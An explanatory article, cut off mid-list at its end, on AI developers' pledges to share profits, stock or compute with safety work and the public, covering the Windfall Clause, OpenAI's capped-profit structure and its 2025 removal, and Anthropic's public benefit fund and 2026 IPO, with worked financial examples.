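# Commitments by AI developers to share returns with safety work and stakeholders over time

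## What a returns-sharing pledge is and what it has to settle

A returns-sharing pledge is a promise by an artificial intelligence developer to give part of what it earns, owns or spends to safety work or to people outside the company. The promised part can be profit, company stock, research money or computing power, and founders sometimes pledge part of their own fortunes. In 2019, OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, limited what its investors could earn, and for several years after that such pledges mostly concerned money that nobody had yet made. That changed in November 2026, when Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, held its initial public offering (IPO) on Nasdaq at a valuation of about $1.5 trillion, according to WGCU's *Investors scramble for a piece of AI giant Anthropic in blockbuster IPO* (2026). Anthropic had already promised 5% of its shares to a public benefit fund. Its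 seven founders had promised 80% of their own holdings, which Pollard (2026), in *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall*, values at $112 billion at the IPO price.

### Four kinds of pledge

A company can promise a share of its profit. *The Windfall Clause* (O'Keefe, Cihon and colleagues, 2020) proposes the most fully worked-out version, a binding advance commitment by AI firms to donate part of any extremely large future profits. The amount a company owes depends on each year's profit, so it owes nothing in a bad year.

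A share pledge is a promise to give company stock, or the money from selling it, to a public purpose. Anthropic's fund is an example. Business Today's *Anthropic commits 5% of its shares to public benefit fund* contrasts it with a donation from annual profit, because the fund's resources depend on the company's value and can be very large even when the company makes no profit.

A safety-budget pledge is a promise to spend a stated part of research money or computing power on safety. The money stays within the company, whose own researchers use the chips and whose managers decide what counts as safety. Outsiders benefit only to the extent that the research turns out to be useful to them.

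A founder's pledge to give away personal wealth does not bind the company. Its dollar value also rises and falls with the share price, so a higher price makes the pledge look more generous. *Anthropic's billionaire cofounders are giving away 80% of their wealth* (Fore, 2026) cites Forbes's estimate that each of the seven founders had $3.7 billion in January 2026, which makes 80% of their combined fortunes about $21 billion. By November, without any further promises, the same pledge was worth $112 billion.

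Press totals tend to combine these kinds of pledge or leave some out, although they come from different parties who could back out separately. The $112 billion pledge in Canelakes (2026), *'Voluntary, revocable'*, covers only the founders. The total in UA.News' *Anthropic’s IPO could direct up to $156 billion to charity*, which relays TechCrunch's estimates, excludes the founders. It adds about $80 billion of stock in the company's fund, $23 billion that employees may have pledged and $53 billion that the company may add to match them. Anthropic's own figure is roughly 20% of its shares, which The Straits Times' *Anthropic to commit 5% stake to new ‘public benefit fund’* breaks down into the fund, the founders' pledge and the employee match.

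### The financial terms, through one small company

An invented company, Larch, sells access to a language model. In one year its customers pay it $1,000 million, which is its revenue. Chips, electricity and salaries cost $900 million, leaving an operating profit of $100 million. After $10 million in interest on its debts and $20 million in tax, its net profit is $70 million. A promise of "1% of profits" could mean 1% of operating profit, of net profit, or of income before income taxes, the measure O'Keefe and colleagues chose, which for Larch is $90 million.

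Larch has 100 million shares trading at $50 each, so its valuation is $5 billion. That is about seventy times its net profit, because buyers are paying for the profits they expect later. Those expectations can change within hours. WGCU reports that Anthropic's shares, priced at $83 in the IPO, opened at $111.50 on their first day and closed at $97.17. At those prices, the value of the founders' 80% fell by about $19 billion between the opening and the close.

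Dilution is the shrinking of an owner's percentage when a company issues new shares. Suppose a charity owns 5 million Larch shares, or 5% of the company, and Larch sells 25 million new shares at $50 each. The charity now owns 4%, though its stake is still worth $250 million because Larch has the buyers' cash. It therefore matters whether somebody promised "5 million shares" or "5% of Larch". Only new shares cause dilution, so sales by existing holders don't change anyone else's percentage. When Anthropic (2026) priced its offering of 980 million shares, about 956 million were new shares sold by the company. Existing holders sold the other 24 million, and Anthropic received no money from those sales.

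Fair value is an accounting estimate of what an asset or liability would fetch in a sale today, and using it can make a company report a large loss in a good year. Suppose Larch's debts are $200 million of notes that the lenders may swap for 4 million shares. At $50 a share, those shares are worth $200 million. If the price doubles, they are worth $400 million, and if Larch carries the notes at fair value, it must record the extra $200 million as a loss. Its accounts then show a loss of $110 million before tax, even though the business did well that year and no additional cash went out. Much the same happened to Anthropic on a larger scale. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, traces a loss of about $80 billion to notes that the company had to revalue because its stock had gone up, while it had positive cash flow of $3.9 billion for the first half of 2026.

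So the base of a pledge, the quantity to which the promised share applies, matters at least as much as the percentage. The table compares Larch in its ordinary year with Anthropic. Anthropic's loss comes from Mowshowitz and its other figures from WGCU. The 1% columns are calculated from the other columns.

| Base | Larch | 1% of it | Anthropic | 1% of it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Revenue | $1,000 million | $10 million | $16.3 billion (first half of 2026) | $163 million |
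| Operating profit | $100 million | $1 million | $1.6 billion (first half of 2026, adjusted) | $16 million |
| Net profit | $70 million | $0.7 million | Loss of about $80 billion | Nothing |
| Valuation | $5,000 million | $50 million | About $1.5 trillion | $15 billion |

A company can give a share of its revenue or profit every year, but it gives a block of stock once. Even so, Larch would have to give 1% of its current net profit every year for about seventy years to match a single gift of 1% of its stock.

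A public benefit corporation is a for-profit company whose directors must balance shareholders' interests with a stated public purpose. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), which it filed before selling shares, lists what its directors must balance: stockholders' financial interests, the interests of people whom the company materially affects, and the responsible development of advanced AI for humanity's long-term benefit. It gives no numerical weights for these. If Larch took the same form, its directors would have a good defence for giving money away, but the form alone would not determine how much they should give.

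A donor-advised fund is a charitable account whose donor gives up ownership of the money immediately and recommends grants later. If Larch's founder moves $20 million of stock into one, she no longer owns it, but a working charity may not receive any of the money for years. UA.News mentions that some Anthropic shares may go into such funds, which could limit their early effect.

### Why developers pledge

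The most common reason given is that AI could concentrate wealth among very few people. O'Keefe and colleagues argue that if firms can easily replace workers with software, a smaller share of income goes to wages and a larger share to owners, and ownership is already concentrated. AI may also favour a few giant firms, since serving one more customer costs little and a system that learns one task may be able to apply its skill to others. A dollar does more for a poor person than for a rich one, so transferring some of the money to poorer people should raise total welfare. It would also keep a few shareholders from gaining outsized political power. Taxes mainly help the citizens of the country that collects them. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, made a similar case when he announced the founders' pledge; Fore quotes his fear of "a level of wealth concentration that will break society".

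O'Keefe and colleagues admit that the economics here is unsettled. If skills transfer badly between fields, for example, there might be many separate monopolies and no global giant. This uncertainty matters little for the Windfall Clause, because a firm that never earns a windfall owes little or nothing under it. It matters more for a share pledge, because shareholders give up the stock whether or not the feared concentration occurs.

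A second argument is that markets pay for too little safety research. Suppose Larch spends $5 million on a method for detecting when a model deceives its users, and publishes it. Every rival can use the method for free. If an unsafe model does damage, much of it falls on people who never bought anything from Larch. Left to itself, Larch will therefore spend less on such work than everyone affected would want. A pledge can fill the gap, provided the money goes to research that the company would not have paid for anyway. Some safety work earns back its cost because customers like models that behave well. Anthropic's *Investing in the public benefit* (2026) puts research on safety and interpretability (the study of what happens inside a model) among the activities that also have "for-profit value" and therefore stay in the company. Its example of what the new fund might address is disruption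 in the labour market, so it would be a mistake to count the fund's roughly $80 billion as safety money.

A pledge can also weaken a developer's incentive to skip safety work in a race. Suppose the first developer to build some powerful system will earn $100 billion, and skipping a round of safety tests would raise Larch's chance of being first from 50% to 60%. Skipping would earn Larch an extra $10 billion on average. If it also exposed Larch to accidents that would cost it $7 billion on average, Larch would still come out ahead, so it would skip the tests. If Larch had pledged away half of the prize, skipping would earn it only $5 billion on average, which is less than the accidents would cost it.

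That arithmetic works only if the promised share is large and managers are racing for money rather than glory or influence. Even then, the pledge doesn't change a rival's motive unless the rival signs too. Sensible drafting also works against slowing the race. O'Keefe and colleagues want a signatory always to be better off with higher profits and able to keep up with firms that have not signed. A share pledge may even encourage speed. Anthropic says its fund's stake can increase as the company grows, which gives everyone who cares about the fund a charitable reason to want growth. For the pledges made so far, slowing the race looks like the weakest of these arguments.

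Companies also have selfish reasons to make a pledge. O'Keefe and colleagues list goodwill among customers, easier recruitment and a lower risk of hostile regulation or expropriation. They cite one study in which firms with a strong reputation for social responsibility paid 38% lower wages than firms with a poor one. Researchers who can build frontier models are scarce and expensive, so even a fraction of that effect would be valuable.

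### The doubt about distant promises

The company gets those private benefits from the day of the announcement, but it pays later or never. Suppose Larch promises $10 billion if it ever earns a windfall, and estimates a one-in-a-thousand chance of that happening twenty years from now. The expected cost is $10 million. Discounted at 10% a year, that is about $1.5 million today, less than Larch's weekly operating profit. A promise costs less today the further away the payment is, and a promise that costs little is weak evidence of what the company will do when it has to pay.

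O'Keefe and colleagues argue that American directors may lawfully sign the Windfall Clause partly because it would be "low-cost in expectation", but elsewhere they recommend it as a costly signal of good intentions. It is hard to maintain both claims fully, because a pledge that is expected to cost little is a weak signal. Their remedy is to have signatories pay small amounts well before profits reach windfall size, which tests the payment process and makes it harder for a firm to claim later that it never meant to be bound. They also have a decent argument for signing early, which is that people bargain more reasonably before they know who will be rich. That helps explain why a company would sign, but whether it later pays depends more on what it would lose by backing out than on the cost of signing.

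The record of personal pledges is not encouraging. Fore reports the criticism that most signers of the Giving Pledge, a public promise by billionaires to donate most of their wealth, have not yet followed through, though those who plan to give by will have not broken their promise. In October 2026, Boston 25 News quoted Brian Mittendorf, an accounting professor at Ohio State University, who described Anthropic's fund as "more of an intention to do things in the future" than a present act. Pollard reports that many Anthropic employees cannot sell or give away most of their shares until spring 2027, which explains some of the delay.

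### The main pledges by date

- March 2019: OpenAI created a for-profit arm that capped investors' returns at a multiple of what they had put in and reserved anything above the cap for its nonprofit parent.
- 2020: O'Keefe and colleagues published the Windfall Clause, a proposal for any AI firm willing to sign.
- July 2023: OpenAI promised 20% of the computing power it had secured by then to research on controlling AI systems more capable than people.
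- October 2025: OpenAI recapitalised, exchanging its capped returns for ordinary stock and giving its nonprofit parent, now the OpenAI Foundation, a stake of about a quarter.
- 2026: Anthropic's founders announced their 80% pledge in January, and in October the company committed 5% of its shares to the Anthropic Public Benefit Fund, subject to stockholder approval.

### Seven questions for any pledge

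Suppose Larch announces that it "will give 1% of its profits to AI safety". This leaves nearly all of the pledge's terms open, even though it sounds definite. Anyone who drafts or judges such a pledge has to determine seven things.

1. What is the base? One per cent of Larch's profit is $1 million or $0.7 million in an ordinary year, depending on which profit it means, and may be nothing in a year when its notes rise in value.
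2. How large is the share, and what is the trigger, the event or threshold that makes a payment due? Larch might owe 1% from the first dollar or only above some level. Anthropic's board may add 2% of the company's shares to the fund for every 50% rise in value. Business Today observed in October that the company had not disclosed the starting point for that rise; UA.News has since given it as the IPO price, which puts the next step at about $124.50 a share.
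3. Who is the recipient, and who chooses? "AI safety" could be an independent institute or Larch's own laboratory down the hall.
4. When does the money move? A company can honour a promise without a date by paying in 2060.
5. Who measures the amount, by what rules? A promise of stock "worth $10 million" requires a different number of shares at the morning's price than at the evening's.
6. What legal force does the promise have? Somebody must be able to hold Larch to it, or else Larch's next chief executive can drop it with a blog post. Canelakes's headline calls the Anthropic founders' pledge "voluntary, revocable".
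7. How can an outsider verify payment? Anthropic plans to publish a public-benefit report on progress toward its mission, according to The Straits Times. To check a pledge, a reader would need something drier: the amount due, the amount paid, the date and the name of whoever received it.

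## Setting a share of profit: the Windfall Clause and capped returns

A promise to share profit has to specify how the share changes as profit grows. A flat 1% would raise very little from a company that dominated the world economy, while a flat 50% would badly hurt a young company that needs the money to expand. Under both the Windfall Clause and OpenAI's original profit cap, the share is small or zero at first and becomes very large as profit grows. The clause is still a proposal, but OpenAI had its cap from 2019 until removing it in 2025, which is some evidence of whether companies keep such promises once they expect large profits.

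### Who signs, and what counts as a windfall

The clause is a contract between a firm and a distributor, a body that receives the money and passes it on. O'Keefe and colleagues define a firm as anyone who builds or uses AI systems capable of earning a windfall, or tries to. Governments and universities could qualify, but the proposal focuses on private companies because they lead the field.

Each year the firm compares its pre-tax profit with gross world product, the value of everything the world's economies produce that year. A profit of at least 1% of gross world product counts as a windfall. O'Keefe and colleagues chose a proportion because a fixed sum that looks enormous today might look ordinary in a much larger economy. The firm uses the whole group's consolidated profit, which includes profit from subsidiaries and from business unrelated to AI.

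The windfall function is the schedule that turns this percentage into an amount owed. O'Keefe and colleagues offer an illustrative one, which they think is unlikely to be the best possible. The dollar column below assumes a gross world product of $120 trillion, a round number close to recent estimates.

| Profit as a share of gross world product | In dollars | Rate on profit within the bracket |
|---|---|---|
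| Up to 0.1% | Up to $120 billion | 0% |
| 0.1% to 1% | $120 billion to $1.2 trillion | 1% |
| 1% to 10% | $1.2 trillion to $12 trillion | 20% |
| Above 10% | Above $12 trillion | 50% |

As with income tax, each rate applies only to the profit inside its bracket, so a firm always keeps more by earning more. It owes $10.8 billion when its profit reaches $1.2 trillion, and 20 cents on the next dollar. If it instead owed 20% of its whole profit as soon as it passed $1.2 trillion, crossing that line would cost it about $240 billion, and its managers would look for ways to earn slightly less.

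The 1% rate is about the share of profit that a typical large American company already gives away. The 20% rate is slightly below the American corporate tax rate, so a firm paying it would in effect pay a second corporate tax. It is hard to imagine a firm reaching the 50% bracket, because even at a generous profit margin of 20%, a firm with profit equal to 10% of gross world product would have revenue equal to half of gross world product.

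### What a firm would owe today

A firm that earns $2 trillion before tax would owe nothing on the first $120 billion, 1% ($10.8 billion) on the next $1,080 billion, and 20% ($160 billion) on the remaining $800 billion. The table also shows the amounts owed on a much smaller and a much larger profit.

| Annual profit | Amount owed | Share of profit |
|---|---|---|
| $200 billion | $0.8 billion | 0.4% |
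| $2 trillion | $170.8 billion | 8.5% |
| $15 trillion | $3.67 trillion | 24.5% |

When O'Keefe and colleagues wrote, the oil company Saudi Aramco was the only firm with enough profit to owe anything. Apple, the most profitable technology company in 2018, earned about 0.06% of gross world product. Technology companies can now reach the threshold, which a firm crosses by earning $30 billion a quarter before tax. Nvidia, which designs most of the chips used to train AI models, and Alphabet, the parent of Google, both appear to have crossed it. Neither would owe much. Alphabet's profit would count even though it comes largely from advertising, because the function depends little on where a profit comes from.

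Anthropic's adjusted operating profit, $1.6 billion for the first half of 2026, would have to grow nearly fortyfold before payments began under the clause. The clause measures income before taxes, and by that measure the company made a loss. No company's profit is close to the $1.2 trillion at which the 20% rate begins.

O'Keefe and colleagues also suggest basing the function on market value, which managers would find harder to lower without angering shareholders. But a firm may then owe money when it has no profit. Anthropic's valuation, for example, equals 1.25% of gross world product.

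Signing, like Larch's distant promise, is cheap only while the payment is unlikely or far off. O'Keefe and colleagues imagine a firm in 2019 with a 1% chance of earning $5 trillion in 2060, when it would owe about $488 billion, and the same every year after that. Discounting at 10% a year, they put the expected cost at $649 million in 2010 dollars, somewhat more than the largest corporate donor gave in 2015. They multiply by 0.9 for each year of delay, whereas the usual method of dividing by 1.1 gives about $1.08 billion. A giant company could bear either sum. But if the chance rises to 10% and the payments start in ten years, the expected cost is about $207 billion. A board that would have signed in the first case might well refuse in the second, so advocates of the clause have to recruit signatories early.

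### Whether the clause would make a race safer

O'Keefe and colleagues designed the clause mainly to spread wealth. To test whether it would also reduce the danger of a race, *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (Bova, Müller and Harack, 2021) adds it to a game-theoretic model that Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman published in 2016.

Several firms compete to build an AI system that would transform society. Each firm's capability is the speed it could reach if it ignored safety. Each firm chooses a level of safety between 0 and 1, the probability that its system will not cause a disaster if it wins. Safety work takes time, so a firm's score is its capability minus its safety, and the firm with the highest score wins.

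The prize is worth 1 to the winner, but a disaster leaves every firm with nothing. A winner with safety *s* therefore expects a payoff of *s*. A loser expects (1 − *e*) × *s*, where *e* is its "enmity", a measure of how bad a rival's victory is on a scale from 0 (as good as winning) to 1 (as bad as a disaster).

Suppose two firms are racing, enmity is 0.5 and the leader's capability is 0.2 above the follower's. If the follower chooses safety of 0.2, the leader can choose 0.4 and stay just ahead. More safety would lose the leader the race, and less would only raise its risk of disaster. The follower expects 0.2 from losing, which is half the leader's 0.4 chance of avoiding disaster, and would expect no more from cutting its own safety slightly to win. Neither firm has a reason to change its safety level, and the world faces a 60% chance of disaster. In general, the winner's safety equals the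 capability gap divided by enmity, up to a maximum of 1, so close races between bitter rivals are the most dangerous.

The firms can also agree that the winner will donate a share *p* of the prize. They may not like where the money goes, so the model includes a "donation enmity", *d*, on the same scale, where 0 means a donated dollar is as good as a dollar of one's own prize and 1 means the donation is as bad as a disaster. The donated part is worth the same to a firm whether it wins or loses, so only the rest is worth racing for, and enmity shrinks from *e* to *e* × (1 − *p*) / (1 − *pd*).

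If the firms pledge half of the prize and the donation enmity is 0.3, enmity in the example falls from 0.5 to about 0.29, and the leader's safety rises from 0.4 to 0.68. If they pledge the whole prize, enmity falls to zero and no firm gains by skimping on safety.

Firms that sign early don't yet know their positions, so Bova and colleagues average over all the capabilities the firms might turn out to have. The next table applies their formulas to two firms with enmity of 0.5, donation enmity of 0.3 and capabilities anywhere between 0 and 2. Two rows use the profit shares a firm would owe under the illustrative windfall function.

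| Share of the prize pledged | Average risk of disaster | Each firm's expected payoff |
|---|---|---|
| None | 22.9% | 0.578 |
| 8.5% (as on a $2 trillion profit) | 21.6% | 0.584 |
| 24.5% (as on a $15 trillion profit) | 19.0% | 0.598 |
| 50% | 14.0% | 0.624 |
| 100% | 0% | 0.700 |

Firms gain from signing here because they value the extra safety more than the money they give up. But the rates O'Keefe and colleagues suggest barely reduce the danger. To eliminate it, firms that sign early have to pledge everything. They would rationally do so only if their donation enmity, meaning how much they dislike the recipients, were below about 0.42. Above that, they would prefer to accept the risk of having no clause.

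That limit rises as the race becomes more dangerous. With five firms instead of two in the example, the average risk of disaster without a clause is about 45%, and each firm's expected payoff drops to 0.33. Firms would then sign a full pledge with a donation enmity as high as 0.67, which is more than their enmity towards each other. They would sign even though they would prefer a rival's victory to the donation, because racing without a clause is so likely to end in disaster.

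Bova and colleagues also consider a late clause, which firms sign once everyone's capability is known. A partial pledge can then be enough to make the leader completely safe. In the race with a gap of 0.2, a pledge of 68% does this and doubles the leader's expected payoff from 0.40 to 0.80. They conclude from results like this that firms would have no incentive to abandon an early clause as they learned more.

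The paper's own formulas give reason to doubt that conclusion. A leader with a comfortable lead would have been fairly safe anyway, so a full pledge costs it money and brings it little. With a donation enmity of 0.3, the leader is better off without the pledge whenever its safety would have been above 0.7 with no clause. In the two-firm example, that happens in about 68% of races. The firm about to owe the money often has the most to gain by leaving, and self-interest alone would not hold it to the agreement.

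The model also requires every competitor to sign before the clause takes effect. This prevents free-riding but gives any single firm a veto. Bova and colleagues assume that only one firm wins, that a disaster would hurt every firm equally, that no firm can earn a windfall without risking a disaster, and that each firm trusts the winner to pay. They offer no data on real companies. The paper makes a good case that a very large, universal and enforceable pledge could reduce racing, but it gives little support to a small pledge by one developer.

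### Objections to the clause

**Investors may prefer firms that did not sign.** If Larch has signed and an equally promising rival has not, an investor hoping for an enormous return will choose the rival, because its owners keep more of any windfall. The more public-spirited firm could then lose the race for lack of money. O'Keefe and colleagues take this concern seriously and suggest letting firms pay in stock. A signatory could then raise money by selling new preferred shares, whose holders would have a stronger claim on windfall profits than the charity.

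A firm's existing owners give up $1 billion whether the firm owes that amount in cash or in stock. If it owes cash, it can sell new shares to raise the money, and if it owes shares, it can spend the same amount buying shares back.

New investors avoid the cost of the clause only if it does not apply to their shares. Suppose a developer signs when it has 100 million shares and exempts any it issues later. If it then sells 300 million more, the clause covers only a quarter of its profit. If it also buys back the original shares, the clause covers almost none. A sturdier arrangement would give a trust, at signing, a special class of shares that are nearly worthless unless profits become enormous. Later investors could see the trust's claim and pay less for their shares to account for it, though it would still cost them something.

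**The rates may be too low.** A firm would keep three quarters of a $15 trillion profit before tax, which some readers of the proposal find absurdly generous. O'Keefe and colleagues want such a firm to keep enough money to reinvest, because it would account for a significant part of the world's economic output. The firm would owe ordinary taxes on top of the donation. If it pays 21 cents of American tax on an extra dollar in the 50% bracket and cannot deduct the donation, it keeps 29 cents. A project that returns 15% a year before tax would then return about 4.4%, which is too little to justify much risk. Rates far above 50% would stop a good deal of useful investment.

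A more serious weakness is that the brackets apply to each firm separately. If one firm made a profit of $10.8 trillion, or 9% of today's gross world product, it would owe about $1.9 trillion. If ten firms split the same profit equally, each would stay in the 1% bracket and together they would owe $96 billion. The public would receive a twentieth as much, although people who lost their jobs to AI would be no better off than if one firm had made all the profit. Lower thresholds would fix this better than higher rates.

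Economic growth also reduces what a firm owes on a given profit. A firm that earned $5 trillion today would owe about $771 billion. If AI had first made the world economy ten times larger, the firm would owe $38 billion on the same profit. That suits a clause meant to address one firm's relative power, but not one meant to cover the costs of adjustment.

**The clause may give the chief executive more power.** *A Windfall Clause for CEO could worsen AI race dynamics* (Larks, 2023) argues that the clause would transfer power from shareholders to the chief executive, since the contract could let the firm's managers choose who receives the donations. Suppose a chief executive owns 10% of a firm with a $2 trillion profit. Without the clause, the executive's share of the profit is $200 billion. With it, that share falls to about $183 billion, but the executive can also direct $171 billion of donations.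 The executive can't spend the donations on personal luxuries but can use them to fund political causes, which may be what a very rich person wants the money for.

So the prize for winning grows, and losing becomes worse. A defeated rival who holds shares in the winner through an index fund receives less from them and sees the winner spend a fortune on causes the rival may detest. Suppose the winner values donations it controls as highly as its own money, while the loser considers them 80% as bad as a disaster. In the two-firm example from Bova and colleagues' model, pledging half of the prize on those terms raises the average risk of disaster from 22.9% to 29.0%.

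O'Keefe and colleagues want this power to go to separate distributors rather than the chief executive. The distributors would have legal duties to the beneficiaries, publish reasons for their decisions and face outside review. Larks doubts that such safeguards would work, since "the benefit of humanity" is too vague for a court to enforce and founders often dominate their boards. Larks would prefer that all firms agree on the same recipients in advance. That seems right, and it would cost the firms nothing when they sign. A pledge should get no credit for making a race safer until its recipients are known.

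### OpenAI's cap on investors' returns

OpenAI began as a nonprofit in 2015 but could not raise enough money in that form to pay for computing power. It therefore created a "capped-profit" company, which it announced in *OpenAI LP* (OpenAI, 2019). Investors and employees could earn a return up to a limit, and everything beyond that limit belonged to the nonprofit. If it succeeded, OpenAI expected to create "orders of magnitude more value" than it would owe investors and employees. Only directors without a financial stake could vote on these payouts.

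First-round investors could receive at most 100 times what they put in. For an investor that put in $10 million, the limit was $1 billion. If its stake earned $400 million, the investor kept all of it and the nonprofit got nothing from the stake. If the stake earned $3 billion, the investor kept $1 billion and the nonprofit received the other $2 billion.

The cap therefore depended on an investor's own return, whereas the Windfall Clause depends on the firm's size in the world economy. The share of further returns that an investor gave up went from zero to 100% in one step. O'Keefe and colleagues mention the cap as a possible variant of their clause, and observe that it more directly prevents a few shareholders from becoming extremely rich. It also creates a group of owners who, after reaching the cap, can gain nothing more from the company's success.

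The limit of 100 times made any payment to the nonprofit a distant prospect. When the company launched, TechCrunch suggested that a limit of 10 or 20 times might have attracted investors just as well. With a limit of 10 times, the investor in the example would have kept $100 million and the nonprofit would have received $2.9 billion.

The famous multiple applied only to that first round, which did not include Microsoft, as Fortune (2019) reported. OpenAI negotiated a separate cap with each later investor. According to *Info on OpenAI's "profit cap"*, a compilation of public statements and press reports, chief executive Sam Altman said in 2021 that the cap was by then in "single digits". Microsoft's target was also in that range. Bloomberg's *Microsoft Targeted $92 Billion Return on Early OpenAI Investment* (2026) cites documents disclosed in court that show the company aiming for about seven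 times the roughly $13 billion it had invested, though this does not establish where its cap lay.

The same compilation cites press reports that the caps would rise by 20% a year from 2025, a change OpenAI had not acknowledged. At that rate, a cap doubles in about four years and grows sixfold in ten. A company that took long enough to become profitable might never have produced returns above the cap for the nonprofit to receive.

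### Why OpenAI removed the cap

In May 2025 Altman wrote that the capped-profit structure had made sense when it looked as if one effort to build artificial general intelligence (AI that matches people across most kinds of work) might dominate. Now that OpenAI had several strong competitors, he wanted it to have ordinary stock. *Four Predictions About OpenAI's Plans To Retain Nonprofit Control*, which quotes his letter, describes pressure from investors as well. Those in the two latest funding rounds had reportedly obtained the right to reclaim $26.6 billion if OpenAI did not free itself from the nonprofit's control by certain deadlines.

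OpenAI also had to buy out the profit rights it had already promised. Muppidi and Holmes reported in *OpenAI Seeks New Financial Concessions From Microsoft, a Top Shareholder* that OpenAI wanted Microsoft to give up its claim on future profits in return for a stake of roughly 33%. Under a deal the parties reached in October 2025, the for-profit arm became a public benefit corporation, and its owners exchanged their capped claims for shares with no cap on returns. Delaware's attorney general issued a statement of no objection, and California's said he would not oppose the plan in court, according to Fortune (2025).

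This is a real case of the objection that investors prefer unbound firms. Altman's argument also exposes a flaw in the original design. A cap is easiest to keep when a developer has no serious rivals, because investors have no better alternative. Competition makes the cap harder to keep just when, according to Bova and colleagues, a shared limit on the prize would do the most good. A cap that bound every leading developer would have avoided this problem, but OpenAI could not create one alone.

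Critics see the change as a huge transfer from the public. Fortune (2025) summarised their complaint as profits meant for charity going instead to venture investors, founders and employees. The Midas Project, a group that monitors AI companies, pointed out that OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, once said the caps would return "all but a fraction" of the money to the world. Zvi Mowshowitz quotes the group's statement in *OpenAI Moves To Complete Potentially The Largest Theft In Human History*. He mocks a calculation that assumes OpenAI will be worth $30.9 trillion, but agrees that most of the money the company might make would come from scenarios where its profits exceed $1 trillion.

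### The cap against a fixed stake

The OpenAI Foundation received a 26% stake in the company in place of the excess profits. OpenAI's *Our structure* valued the stake at about $130 billion. Whether that was a good exchange depends on how much the company eventually earns for its owners, and on how much the capped investors and employees could have taken first. OpenAI negotiated the caps privately, so the table shows results for two possible totals, $250 billion and $1 trillion. It treats the company's value as the sum available to all its owners, and ignores taxes, delays and later sales of shares.

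| Value of the company | Nonprofit's part if caps total $250 billion | Nonprofit's part if caps total $1 trillion | 26% stake |
|---|---|---|---|
| $200 billion | Nothing | Nothing | $52 billion |
| $1 trillion | $750 billion | Nothing | $260 billion |
| $10 trillion | $9.75 trillion | $9 trillion | $2.6 trillion |

When the company's value is low, the stake is better for the nonprofit, because under a cap the nonprofit is paid last and nothing is left for it. When the value is very high, the cap is better by trillions. Between these extremes, the better arrangement depends on the total of the caps. The two are equal when the company is worth about 1.35 times that total, which is $338 billion if the caps total $250 billion and $1.35 trillion if they total $1 trillion. Caps that rose by 20% a year would steadily raise the break-even point. After ten years, the $1 trillion total would be about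 $6.2 trillion, and the nonprofit would receive $3.8 trillion from a $10 trillion company, still more than the stake would give it.

The cap and the stake differ in risk as well as in average payout. If OpenAI has a 90% chance of ending up worth $1 trillion and a 10% chance of $10 trillion, and the caps total $1 trillion, the nonprofit's expected receipts are $900 billion under the cap and $494 billion with the stake. But under the cap it has a 90% chance of receiving nothing. A foundation that wants to fund research in the next few years should prefer the stake, which has value now. The cap was a much stronger promise for keeping a handful of investors from owning a large part of the world economy.

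A drafter can combine the two by giving a charity ordinary shares at the start and a rising proportion of returns above a very high level. OpenAI's deal does this in a limited way through a warrant (a right to receive more shares), which gives the Foundation "significant additional equity" if the share price rises more than tenfold after 15 years. Outsiders can't work out how much of the old cap the warrant restores without knowing the number of shares.

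## Pledging company stock: the Anthropic fund and the OpenAI Foundation

OpenAI's nonprofit gave up a claim on distant profits in exchange for stock. Anthropic pledged stock from the start. Judging by its accounts, the reason seems to be that a developer that spends nearly all its revenue on chips and electricity has very little profit to share, but investors may already value it at more than a trillion dollars.

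### Why a developer with little profit gives stock

Anthropic made an operating profit of $974 million in the second quarter of 2026 and an operating loss of $567 million in the third. *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo, 2026) attributes the loss to spending on short-term computing power. A pledge of 1% of operating profit would have produced about $10 million in the second quarter and nothing in the third. Five per cent of the company's stock was worth about $70 billion at the IPO price. Even if Anthropic repeated its second-quarter profit every quarter and gave all of it away, it would need about 18 years to give that much.

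The company also needs its cash. Observer's *Dario Amodei Undeterred by Claude’s Growing Costs as Anthropic Begins IPO Journey* (2026) reports that Anthropic owes $70.7 billion under leases and purchase contracts in the year to September 2027, nearly all of it for computing. A cash gift the size of the fund would have equaled a year of those payments.

A company can give away new stock without spending cash, but the gift reduces the value of the other shareholders' holdings. Suppose Larch, with its 100 million shares at $50 each, wants a charity to own 5% of the company. It issues about 5.26 million new shares and gives them to the charity. No money comes in, so Larch is still worth $5 billion, and each share is now worth $47.50. The other shareholders have lost 5% of the value of their holdings. They lost nothing when Larch sold new shares in the earlier example, because the cash from the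 sale made up for their smaller percentage of the company. Larch has also given up the chance to sell the donated shares and buy chips with the proceeds.

Anthropic announced its fund on 18 October 2026, a month before the IPO. People who bought stock in November knew about the pledge and could offer a little less, so most of its cost probably fell on those who already owned shares.

From then on, the gift's value rises and falls with the company's, and if Anthropic fails, the fund's shares will be worth nothing. Canelakes describes Anthropic's giving as only as big as its share price. The shares fell from $97.17 at the close of their first day, according to WGCU, to $88.91 at the close of their second, according to *Anthropic After the IPO* (Zinner, 2026). That reduced the value of the fund's 5% stake by about $7 billion.

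Pledging stock has an advantage when the money is meant for people whom AI puts out of work. If AI replaces many workers, the companies selling it will probably be very valuable, so the fund would be largest when those workers need it most. Stock is much less suited to helping the victims of accidents. If an Anthropic model caused a disaster, the share price would fall just as the victims needed money. Stock also suits safety research poorly, because the research is most useful before anyone knows whether the company will succeed. A developer that wants to pay for such research should therefore promise some cash or sell part of the stock early.

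### What Anthropic has promised its fund

The Anthropic Public Benefit Fund is to be a limited liability company that Anthropic wholly owns. It would start with 5% of Anthropic's shares. The board may then add 2% for every 50% rise in the company's value above a baseline. Anthropic has ruled out using the fund's equity for lobbying or political donations.

The Stochastic Parrot's *Anthropic's 5% Fund Is Subject to Stockholder Approval* (2026), an editorial on a machine-run news site, noted that the October announcement had left out the date of the approval, the class of share, the fund's governance and the baseline. Later reports supplied some of these details. According to Faisal (2026), in *Anthropic's Record IPO Could Route $156 Billion to Charity*, the 5% consists of about 847 million Class N shares. These carry the same claim on profits as the Class A shares that the public bought, but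 no vote on ordinary matters. According to Anthropic's registration statement, Class N shares generally turn into Class A when their holder sells them to an unrelated buyer. The fund therefore can't vote its stock, as Mowshowitz points out, though an investor who buys from it can.

The number of shares is more informative than the percentage, because a company can count its shares in several ways:

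- In October, Protos' *Anthropic was keeping its IPO share price secret* worked with a count of 16.9 billion. The fund's 847 million shares are 5% of that.
- A valuation of $1.5 trillion at the IPO price of $83 implies about 18 billion shares after the offering, of which the fund's block is about 4.7%.
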